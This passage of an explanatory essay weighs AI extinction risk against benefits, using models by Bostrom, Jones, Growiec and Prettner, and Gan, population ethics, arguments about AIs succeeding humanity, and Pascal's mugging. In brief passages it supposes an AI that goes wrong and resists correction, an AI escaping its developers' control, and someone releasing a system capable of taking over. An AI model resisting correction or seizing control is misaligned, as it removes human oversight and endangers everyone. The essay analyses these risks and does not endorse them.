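where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without AI and with a successful AI, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life in each case. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom's first model accepts an extinction risk of up to 97%, compared with 29% in Jones's, mostly because it assumes a larger medical benefit. AI doubles life expectancy in Jones's model and multiplies it by 35 in Bostrom's. Bostrom's first model also doesn't discount future years of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as a year now, and the 97% limit falls to 44%.

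### How long to wait

A patient may also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk from AI by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The planner should launch once another year of research would save no more lives than the delay would cost. This happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

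where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long the planner waits, but not how much risk the planner finally accepts. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
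| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current value each year. After nearly nine years it is 32%, and another year of research would remove about 1.6 percentage points. But in that year 2.5% of people would die of other causes, and about two-thirds of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would lose about as many lives as it saved. Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, unless the starting risk is extreme.

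Discounting makes the planner in this model wait longer before launching AI, because the centuries of life after a successful launch count for less. At 3% a year, the wait in this example rises from nearly 9 years to 15. But if life after AI would be twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from about 8.5 years to under 6, because a planner who discounts the future wants the better life sooner.

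Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns to years of life, using a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This is much lower than Jones's γ, but it applies to years of life rather than consumption. In the simplest comparison, a life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%.

If years beyond about 70 add little to a life, as some people think, the best launch date is much later. Bostrom suspects that these people are thinking of illness and loneliness in old age, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

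Bostrom's more elaborate models let the rate of safety progress vary. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress for some months and slower progress afterwards. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause there for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developers can also run safety tests during the pause, they should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

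The best delay is far longer when the background danger threatens humanity rather than individuals. Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats amount to 0.1% a year, and safety research cuts an initial 50% AI risk by a twentieth each year, the formula above gives a wait of about 64 years and a 2% risk at launch. Whether to use 0.1% or the 2.5% yearly death rate depends on how much future generations count.

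Calculations of the best delay are also easy to get wrong. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported that his code had found local instead of global optima, and that with corrected code a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In online discussions, many readers objected to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. He replied that he does not endorse this as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one group in a moral parliament.

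His results are sensitive to small departures from the moral view he assumes, though it is reasonable to study one view at a time. One reader asked what would happen if present people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example that starts at 50%, the wait would grow from about 9 years to 22, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. Someone who cares mainly, but not only, about people now alive might prefer the longer wait.

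A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The 97% limit would then apply to a plan that killed 97% of humanity for certain and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life. Most people would find this plan monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how unequally the plan would treat people. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks he favours the plan, but in making it he also concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch.

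The models also leave out much of what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, utility and survival do not fully describe a good life. Bostrom's readers mentioned wanting their children to flourish, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss love for other people, but he expects its effects on the preferred launch date to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

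Some critics feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure leaves people alive and miserable, life-extending medicine could prolong their suffering. If half of all failures killed everyone and the other half gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as present life is good, the 97% limit would fall to 65%.

Other readers wanted an estimate of what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, and models a large fall in the death rate, but does not estimate how likely that is. In the example that starts at 50%, halving the ordinary death rate would lengthen the best wait from about 9 years to 19.

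Critics also worried that people would quote the paper as advice. Bostrom writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and partly because a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military projects or becoming permanent. The worry was still justified. The newsletter Import AI's *Timing superintelligence; AIs solve frontier math proofs; a new ML research benchmark* (2026) summarised his argument as "so we should go for it", though it also mentioned a possible late pause. Häggström, who opposes speeding up AI, reads the paper as arguing for it, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper's memorable slogan about moving swiftly makes both readings easier.

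### A planner who hardly ever builds AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model much like Jones's. Their planner chooses between an economy that grows by 1.75% a year with no risk from AI and one that grows by 30% a year after an AI takes over most important decisions. In their main case, where γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the planner should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) The cutoff rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 when γ is 2.

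In another scenario, the AI is friendly at first but later goes wrong and resists correction. The planner accepts certain extinction as long as it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This is consistent with refusing a 0.3% risk today because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has only about 0.28% of the weight it would have if it began today. If the danger instead keeps growing as people get richer, the planner in the main case never builds the AI.

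Growiec and Prettner get a much lower cutoff than Jones mainly because they value life so highly. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today, whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility at zero for someone consuming just enough to survive, and their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. Raising γ makes extra wealth less valuable in both models, but in theirs it also makes present life vastly more valuable.

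They also assume that AI does not lengthen life. The next table shows the effect of changing each of these assumptions in their main case. For the lower death rate, one percentage point of the 3% discount rate represents yearly deaths, which AI then halves.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.28% |
| A year of life is worth six years' consumption | 16% |
| AI halves the death rate | 17% |
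| Both changes | 30% |

Each change alone raises the cutoff more than fiftyfold, and together they bring it close to Jones's 29%. The disagreement therefore depends little on how fast AI would make the economy grow.

Jones's value of life seems closer to how people behave. Someone who valued a year of life at $17 million would spend almost everything they had on avoiding small risks, which hardly anyone does. But the official figures he uses concern small risks to individuals, and may be a poor guide to weighing human extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution may have made people more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once than to an equal danger that strikes individuals separately.

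They are right that faster growth alone is a weak reason to risk extinction if γ is above 1. But their result has little bearing on an AI that could cure most diseases. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, which would be a reason to build it, but they think it probably adds far more risk than it removes.

### What safety is worth

These authors agree much more closely about spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

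The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety research could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP on it would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, even if future generations count for nothing. That would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.5%, the best share would be 8.3%.

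Jones also tries many combinations of assumptions, and the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety averages more than 8%. Spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most cases, and spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and research does little to reduce it. The least certain input is how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody has ever spent close to that much on AI safety.

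Accepting a 29% risk, as in one of Jones's papers, is compatible with spending 15.8% of GDP to reduce a 1% risk, as in another. Similarly, a patient may accept a dangerous operation when the only alternative is death, and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up even more. With log utility, it would sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the model's economy grows by 30% a year after the AI takes over, so people would reach any given living standard about seven years later.

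### Slowing down in practice

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what a single AI developer would have to give up for safety. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot catch up. Catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of AI, whether or not they die.

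The developer can keep both promises by working on safety first. In Gan's scenario its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is much less productive than expected, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as expected, starting with seven and a half months of safety work is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose about 4%.

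The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is too unproductive, no plan can meet both commitments. But Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so readers can use the results without accepting a particular value of life. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would refuse an 8% risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth alone, but would accept it if AI also halved the death rate.

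Real developers may not behave like any of these planners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two competing developers with a planner who counts the harm a catastrophe would do to both. In its model, the developers with the strongest reason to race are those who worry most about extinction and think their rival is careless. A developer who agreed with the planner about how much risk is acceptable might still launch too early, because waiting would let a rival they trust less launch instead.

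## Whose welfare the sum includes

Two people can agree on every probability about AI and still give opposite advice, because they count different lives. Suppose that pausing AI for ten years would cut the chance that it kills everyone from 2% to 1%. If only people now alive count, the pause saves 80 million lives on average. But about 68 million people will die of other causes in each of those years, and if AI could have saved them all, 680 million people would die because of the pause. Someone who counts only the living should therefore oppose it. Someone who also counts everyone who might be born later would probably support it, and someone who counts the AIs too could support or oppose it.

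### People who do not exist yet

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. (Schubert and colleagues adapted their question about an 80% catastrophe from this passage.) Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Parfit thought utilitarians would agree with him because of the happiness at stake, and people who care most about science, art and moral progress would agree because these have barely begun.

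The same reasoning underlies Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of rapid technological development, even though he estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses about 100 trillion possible lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. In his 2026 paper, when Bostrom counted only people now alive, the best delays were mostly measured in years.

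In 2013 he offered a more cautious estimate that leaves out space travel and minds in computers. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. In Parfit's comparison, the first war would kill 7.9 billion of today's eight billion people. The second would also kill the remaining 80 million and so prevent those 10¹⁶ lives, which is over a million times the number of people killed in the first war.

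If only people now alive count, the one-in-a-million risk that troubled Häggström means 8,000 expected deaths, and AI could make up for it by giving each person 21 extra minutes of life. Including future people raises the expected loss to ten billion lives, more than the whole present population. To make up for that, AI would have to give each living person about 125 extra years.

Whether future lives belong in the sum is a moral question. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On that view, human extinction would not deprive anyone of the lives that never begin, because the people who would have lived them would never exist.

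Parfit also gave the best-known argument against leaving future people out. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the population will consist of entirely different people than it would have otherwise. Suppose that releasing AI early would make the people of 2200 miserable, and that waiting ten years would result in different people who prosper. If only people who will exist either way count, the misery is no reason to wait, because waiting would not help any of the people who would have suffered it. Few people can accept that conclusion. But someone can care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, without thinking that an empty planet is as bad as 10¹⁶ deaths.

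### How long the future lasts

Even someone who counts future people equally may doubt that there will be 10¹⁶ of them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), argues that such figures leave out the dangers of later centuries. Even if humanity survived AI, it would have to survive every other danger for ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average extinction risk would have to be less than about two in a million per century. Toby Ord, one of the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk, puts that risk at one in six over the next hundred years.

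In another paper, Thorstad uses a simple model to show how much this matters. Suppose that each century of human life has the value v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through the present century, it can expect a future worth about v / r. Lowering the present risk by an amount d is therefore worth

d × v / r.

Since d can't be larger than r, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most v, the value of a single century. The next table applies the model to a one-in-a-million risk from AI, using Bostrom's population of a billion.

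| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected future lives | Extra life each living person needs in return |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 125 years |
| 1% | 100 billion | 11 hours |
| 20% | 5 billion | 54 minutes |
| Future people not counted | n/a | 21 minutes |

So a pessimist about the long run has less reason to make sacrifices for it. Thorstad adds that populations may not stay as large as the planet can support, since birth rates are falling in most of the world.

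Defenders of the large figures reply that the danger may be temporary. Humanity has recently become able to destroy itself but has not yet learned how to prevent that. If it survives this "time of perils", the risk may fall close to zero for good. Thorstad doubts this, because he thinks that settling other planets, the usual reason for optimism, will probably come too late to help and would not protect people from every danger. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that nobody needs to be confident in the idea. If there is a 1% chance that the later risk vanishes, the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹⁴. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of at least 100 million lives, a thousand times as many as under a constant risk of 1%.

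Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but it makes nearly all the value of the future depend on one unlikely scenario, and some people distrust expected value in such cases. The reply also weakens the case for a permanent ban on AI. A well-designed superintelligence is one of the few things that could plausibly guard humanity for a billion years, so someone who expects the time of perils to end that way has a strong reason to delay AI until it is safe, and an equally strong reason to allow it eventually.

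### AIs as successors

Bostrom treats extinction as the loss of the whole future. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that a strict utilitarian can't assume this about extinction caused by AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to build another civilization, but AIs that killed everyone would survive and could fill the galaxy with AI minds. The loss would then be only the difference in value between the human future and the AI one. Since total utilitarianism counts wellbeing no matter who has it, Barnett thinks people who use it to argue for delaying AI are relying on an unstated preference for the human species.

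He gives some reasons to think the AIs' lives would count. Octopuses and humans probably both have experiences, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm, so consciousness may arise easily in complex minds. According to most scientific theories, consciousness doesn't require biology. Even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might enjoy achieving it, as people enjoy buying luxury watches.

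Barnett says extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed. But he argues that everyone now alive will die anyway without better medicine, and that other people will replace them. He finds it hard to see why replacement by AIs should be much worse than replacement by future humans. He therefore gives most weight to the living, and he thinks delay harms them. (The calculation about a ten-year pause at the start of this section is his.) He supports research on making AIs share human preferences because it would benefit people now alive.

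He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AIs will feel nothing or will suffer, but says hardly anyone defends either claim in detail. Several readers answered that the burden of proof is on him, because people certainly have experiences and AIs may not.

Another reader gave a model of why human control should matter even to someone with no preference for the human species. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, while the AIs' values are a random draw from the million. Your values then get a thousandth of the weight if humans stay in charge and, on average, a millionth if the AIs take over. Barnett answers that AIs learn from human writing, so the draw is not random. If they drew only from the human thousand, the advantage of human control would disappear. He adds that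 human values change too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago.

Others pointed out that people who survive can still create happy AIs later, but nobody can bring humanity back after extinction. This is a good reason for a utilitarian to wait, if future people would want to create such AIs. Barnett thinks most people will spend their resources on themselves and their families.

He is right about the standard argument. Anyone who multiplies the risk from AI by 10¹⁶ lost lives is assuming that whatever comes after humanity is worth nothing, and that assumption needs a defence. But it doesn't follow that a utilitarian can suspend judgment about the AIs and let the interests of living people decide. The table shows the net effect of the ten-year pause if every life counts equally and the AIs' civilization is worth a given fraction of the human future it replaces.

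| Who counts | Net effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 600 million lives lost |
| Later generations too, with a 1% extinction risk per century | 400 million lives gained |
| Later generations too, 10¹⁶ lives | 100 trillion lives gained |
| The AIs as well, if their future is worth 90% of ours | the equivalent of 10 trillion lives gained |
| The AIs as well, if their future is worth 110% of ours | the equivalent of 10 trillion lives lost |

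Once 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, people now alive affect the result only if the human and AI futures differ in value by less than about six parts in a million. A utilitarian's best estimates of the two are very unlikely to be that close. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether she expects the AIs' future to be even slightly better or worse than the human one, and nobody has the evidence to tell which it would be.

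### Utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that total utilitarianism could imply that AIs should replace humans. He also argues that many people at AI companies lean towards this theory and might risk human extinction as a result. The claim about the theory needs different evidence from the claims about people.

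The argument about the theory starts from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more pleasure from every resource than anyone else does that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A conscious AI might get more pleasure from a watt of electricity than a person could, and there could be far more AIs than people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and consider giving them 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks's comparison of the human share to a terrarium is a little unfair, because 0.01% of everything within reach would make people far richer than they are now, and Shulman and Bostrom offer the split as a compromise that gives both sides most of what they want.

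But Hendrycks is right about what happens when no compromise is available. If humans account for 0.01% of the value of the future, a strict total utilitarian should give them up for any plan that raises the chance of a good future for the AIs by more than about one part in 10,000. Hendrycks fears that if voters decided to keep humans permanently in charge, a utilitarian who thought this was too great a loss for the AIs might release a system capable of taking over.

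The conclusion also requires that the AIs have experiences, that these are good, and that whoever takes control keeps them good. A good comment on the last point appears under *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post sharing the essay with effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). It argues that an AI that escapes its developers' control won't aim at anyone's wellbeing, human or artificial. So even a utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy AIs has reason to fear the ones that companies might build by mistake.

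This problem also arises for people who aren't utilitarians. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They find that all three endorse general principles that invite people to put human interests far below those of animals or near-future AIs, and play this down. Anyone who bases moral concern on the capacity for suffering has to explain why vast numbers of conscious AIs would not outweigh humanity.

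Hendrycks's evidence about people is much weaker. He says a large fraction of those who develop AI hold or lean heavily towards utilitarianism, but he cites no survey. His only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because AIs will be morally better than people, and one in twenty because AIs will be fitter to survive. If both estimates are right and the two groups don't overlap, 85% of the profession would not accept extinction on either ground. People can also believe that AI will be morally superior without being utilitarians. Hendrycks also lists senior staff at Anthropic who have lived with or married leading effective altruists, but those relationships don't establish what risks the staff would accept. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

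There is better evidence that some prominent people in AI would accept AI replacing humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, said that "we should not resist succession". In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier says such views are common at AI researchers' dinners and parties. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution (testimony on openparliament.ca). But these accounts mostly concern evolution and intelligence, not the sum of wellbeing. Hendrycks classes Page and Sutton as accelerationists, who want more intelligence in the universe, and considers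 them less dangerous than utilitarians.

Anthropic staff have described extinction as something to fear. Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, his colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. None of them mentioned the happiness of AIs. Their statements are good evidence that people at AI companies knowingly take part in a gamble, but competition, money and the hope of curing diseases could explain that without any utilitarian theory.

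Few people have answered the essay in public. The person who wrote the post to effective altruists called it excellent and well informed, but later said he didn't share its hostility to utilitarianism. One reader said effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with being ready to accept it. This reader also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes where it leads, arguing that slave owners would have disliked where it led too.

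### Counting people by connection

Hendrycks proposes a different way to decide who counts. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that each person should weight the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are to that person. The value of an outcome is

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ,

where w is each individual's wellbeing and c is their connectedness, a number between 0 and 1. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Eigenism puts most people somewhere in between.

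Hendrycks measures connectedness by treating a person's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, values and shared projects. Someone else's connectedness to that person is the fraction of those pieces they also carry, with the credit for each piece divided equally among everyone who carries it. A memory that only two people share therefore counts for much more than the ability to speak English. The same measure can apply to a community, with its laws, history and relationships as the pieces.

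This prevents replacement because the scores can never add up to more than 1. Suppose that a billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, and that a hundred trillion AIs could replace them, each with a wellbeing of 1. A total utilitarian prefers the AIs because their total wellbeing is 100 trillion, compared with 100 billion for the people. If the people carry all of their community's pattern, the community's wellbeing score is 100 while they are alive. If the AIs carry 5% of the pattern, that score falls to 0.05 after the replacement, and adding more AIs like them would not raise it.

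The obvious objection is that people who are far away or unlike us don't matter less for that reason. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Bentham's Bulldog imagines two strangers who are identical except that one shares his favourite colour. Eigenism gives him more reason to care about that one. By his reading of Hendrycks's own rough estimates, a person should count herself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, so her enjoying one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. (Bentham's Bulldog is Matthew Adelstein, whom *Suicidal Compassion* later criticised for wanting to hand control to AIs, but his objections came first and don't depend on that view.)

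Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says that race gives people only negligible reasons to favour one another, but critics reply that it gives them none. He could avoid some of this criticism by counting shared history and relationships but not resemblance, and he admits there may be better measures of connectedness than his. A parent's special concern for her child then wouldn't depend on how alike they are. But strangers would still count for very little, and many people who reject utilitarianism do so because they think every person has rights that don't depend on who knows them.

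Because eigenism divides up a fixed amount of concern, it also faces Parfit's objection to average utilitarianism. In a world of people in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would improve the score, because part of that concern would shift to them from people who are worse off.

Eigenism also might not protect people once AIs are making the decisions. An AI that followed it would weight humans by their connection to the AI. Hendrycks warns that a model serving hundreds of millions of users in the same generic way "loses nothing of itself" if it destroys one of them. He proposes giving each AI a long private history with particular people, so that harming them would damage part of its own identity. But the AI would then have much less reason to protect anyone other than its own users.

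### What the sum can't decide

Eigenism and the views it opposes all add and multiply, but they differ on the weights, which have to be set before anyone can calculate. More research may show whether AIs have experiences and how intense these are, but not whether a happy AI would make up for a dead person or whether someone who is never born has lost anything.

A person cannot avoid choosing whose welfare to count by giving every view some weight, because with 10¹⁶ lives at stake the weights she chose would determine the answer. Leaving out future people and AIs to keep the calculation simple is also a moral judgment, and for the ten-year pause it changes the result from a gain of 100 trillion lives to a loss of 600 million.

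People can give reasons for these judgments, as Parfit did with the two wars and Hendrycks did with the utility monster. But both men asked readers to consult their intuitions about a case, and many defenders of calculation distrust that method when someone uses it to reject a 2% risk. Anyone who uses intuition to decide whose lives to count can't dismiss an objection to the result merely because it is an intuition, and has to explain why their own intuition is more trustworthy.

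## Very small probabilities of enormous outcomes

Once future generations count, a probability normally too small to notice can decide what a person ought to do. Häggström is already troubled by a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, because it means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. At a risk of 1 in 10³⁰, the expected deaths fall to less than a billionth of a billionth of one, and adding 10¹⁶ future people still leaves the figure far below one. But Bostrom has also made much larger estimates of the future population, which allow for settling other galaxies or running human minds on computers. Häggström points out that on some of these estimates, a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. In his view even crossing a street carries a greater risk of catastrophe than that, so anyone who took these calculations literally would have to weigh trillions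 of expected deaths before crossing.

### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal thinks repayment is much less likely, because he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected return of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

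Pascal loses his wallet because his value scale is unbounded, which means that however good an outcome is, another could be any number of times better. On such a scale, any chance of a prize above zero, however small, beats a certain good if the prize is valuable enough. If the chance is p, the prize must be more than 1/p times as valuable as the certain good.

Yudkowsky (2007), who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why it may not be enough for the probability to fall as the promise grows, as it did when the mugger was offering money. He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary notation. A much smaller number of the same type is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on through 7.6 trillion threes. Yet a few symbols can define either number. On one standard way of assigning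 probabilities, a claim becomes less likely as its shortest full description gets longer. Naming a bigger number therefore makes the threat only slightly less likely but vastly more serious.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that paying might be just as likely to kill all those people as refusing. But the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, because with so many lives at stake even a tiny difference would determine which choice had the higher expected value. Another reader warned that paying would attract more muggers. That is a good reason to refuse in ordinary life, but here the harm from future muggings is tiny compared with the threatened loss of life. Yudkowsky found no satisfactory answer, but he wrote that he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than pay.

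### Two thousand good trades

Another argument for fanaticism doesn't assume the expected-value rule, so it would apply even if the mugging showed that rule to be wrong. Suppose a rescuer can save one person for certain. Someone offers her a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of people she could save by ten and reduces her chance of success by 1% of its current level. The first trade gives her a 99% chance of saving ten people, and the second a 98.01% chance of saving a hundred.

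| Trades accepted | Chance of saving anyone | People saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 billion |
| 69 | just under 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade looks excellent. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the final chance of two in a billion is better than saving a life for certain. The same argument works if she starts with a billion people instead of one, and more trades would make the final chance as small as anyone likes.

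Carlsmith's coin flips led to a similar conclusion, but only for someone who is neutral about risk. Here the rescuer only has to agree that saving some larger number of people, however large, would make up for a 1% cut in her chances. Many people who dislike risk would agree. For example, if she values an outcome by the square root of the number of people saved, saving ten times as many people is still about three times as valuable.

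To avoid the conclusion, she has to refuse one of the trades. It is hard to see which, because every trade has the same terms and there is no natural cutoff between high and low probabilities.

### Recklessness, timidity or a circle

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works, and then repeats the offer. After 50,000 trades, the chance is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

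Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles is reckless, timid or intransitive. Recklessness, their name for fanaticism, means giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Timidity means refusing, at some point, even a slight cut in probability, however much the prize grows. A person with intransitive preferences thinks each ticket better than the last but doesn't think the final ticket better than the first. If she prefers the first, the devil can charge her to go back to it and then start again, as in the money pump.

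Timidity is harder to defend than it looks, though it is most people's first thought. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of starting a machine that will save 1,000 people. A timid person might say that no 9.9% chance could be better, however many people it would save. Now an engineer modifies the machine so that, if it starts, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine saves either 10¹⁰⁰³ people or nobody, so the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³. If every modification was an improvement, the timid person was wrong. If one was not, she must turn down a nearly certain tenfold increase in the number of people the machine saves if it starts, to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one person fewer.

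Fanaticism also has absurd implications. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A person who ranks the game by its expected value would therefore trade any prize he won for another turn, and he would know this before playing.

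A fanatic must also prefer the slightest chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain an infinite good is impossible. They can either build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve the infinite good. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and might never stop.

Being uncertain about ethics doesn't let a person avoid fanaticism. Suppose she gives fanaticism only a small probability and weighs moral theories by the expected-choiceworthiness method described earlier. If one theory puts no limit on value, her weighted total has no limit either, so her choices will still be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas think this result could just as well be a reason to reject the method.

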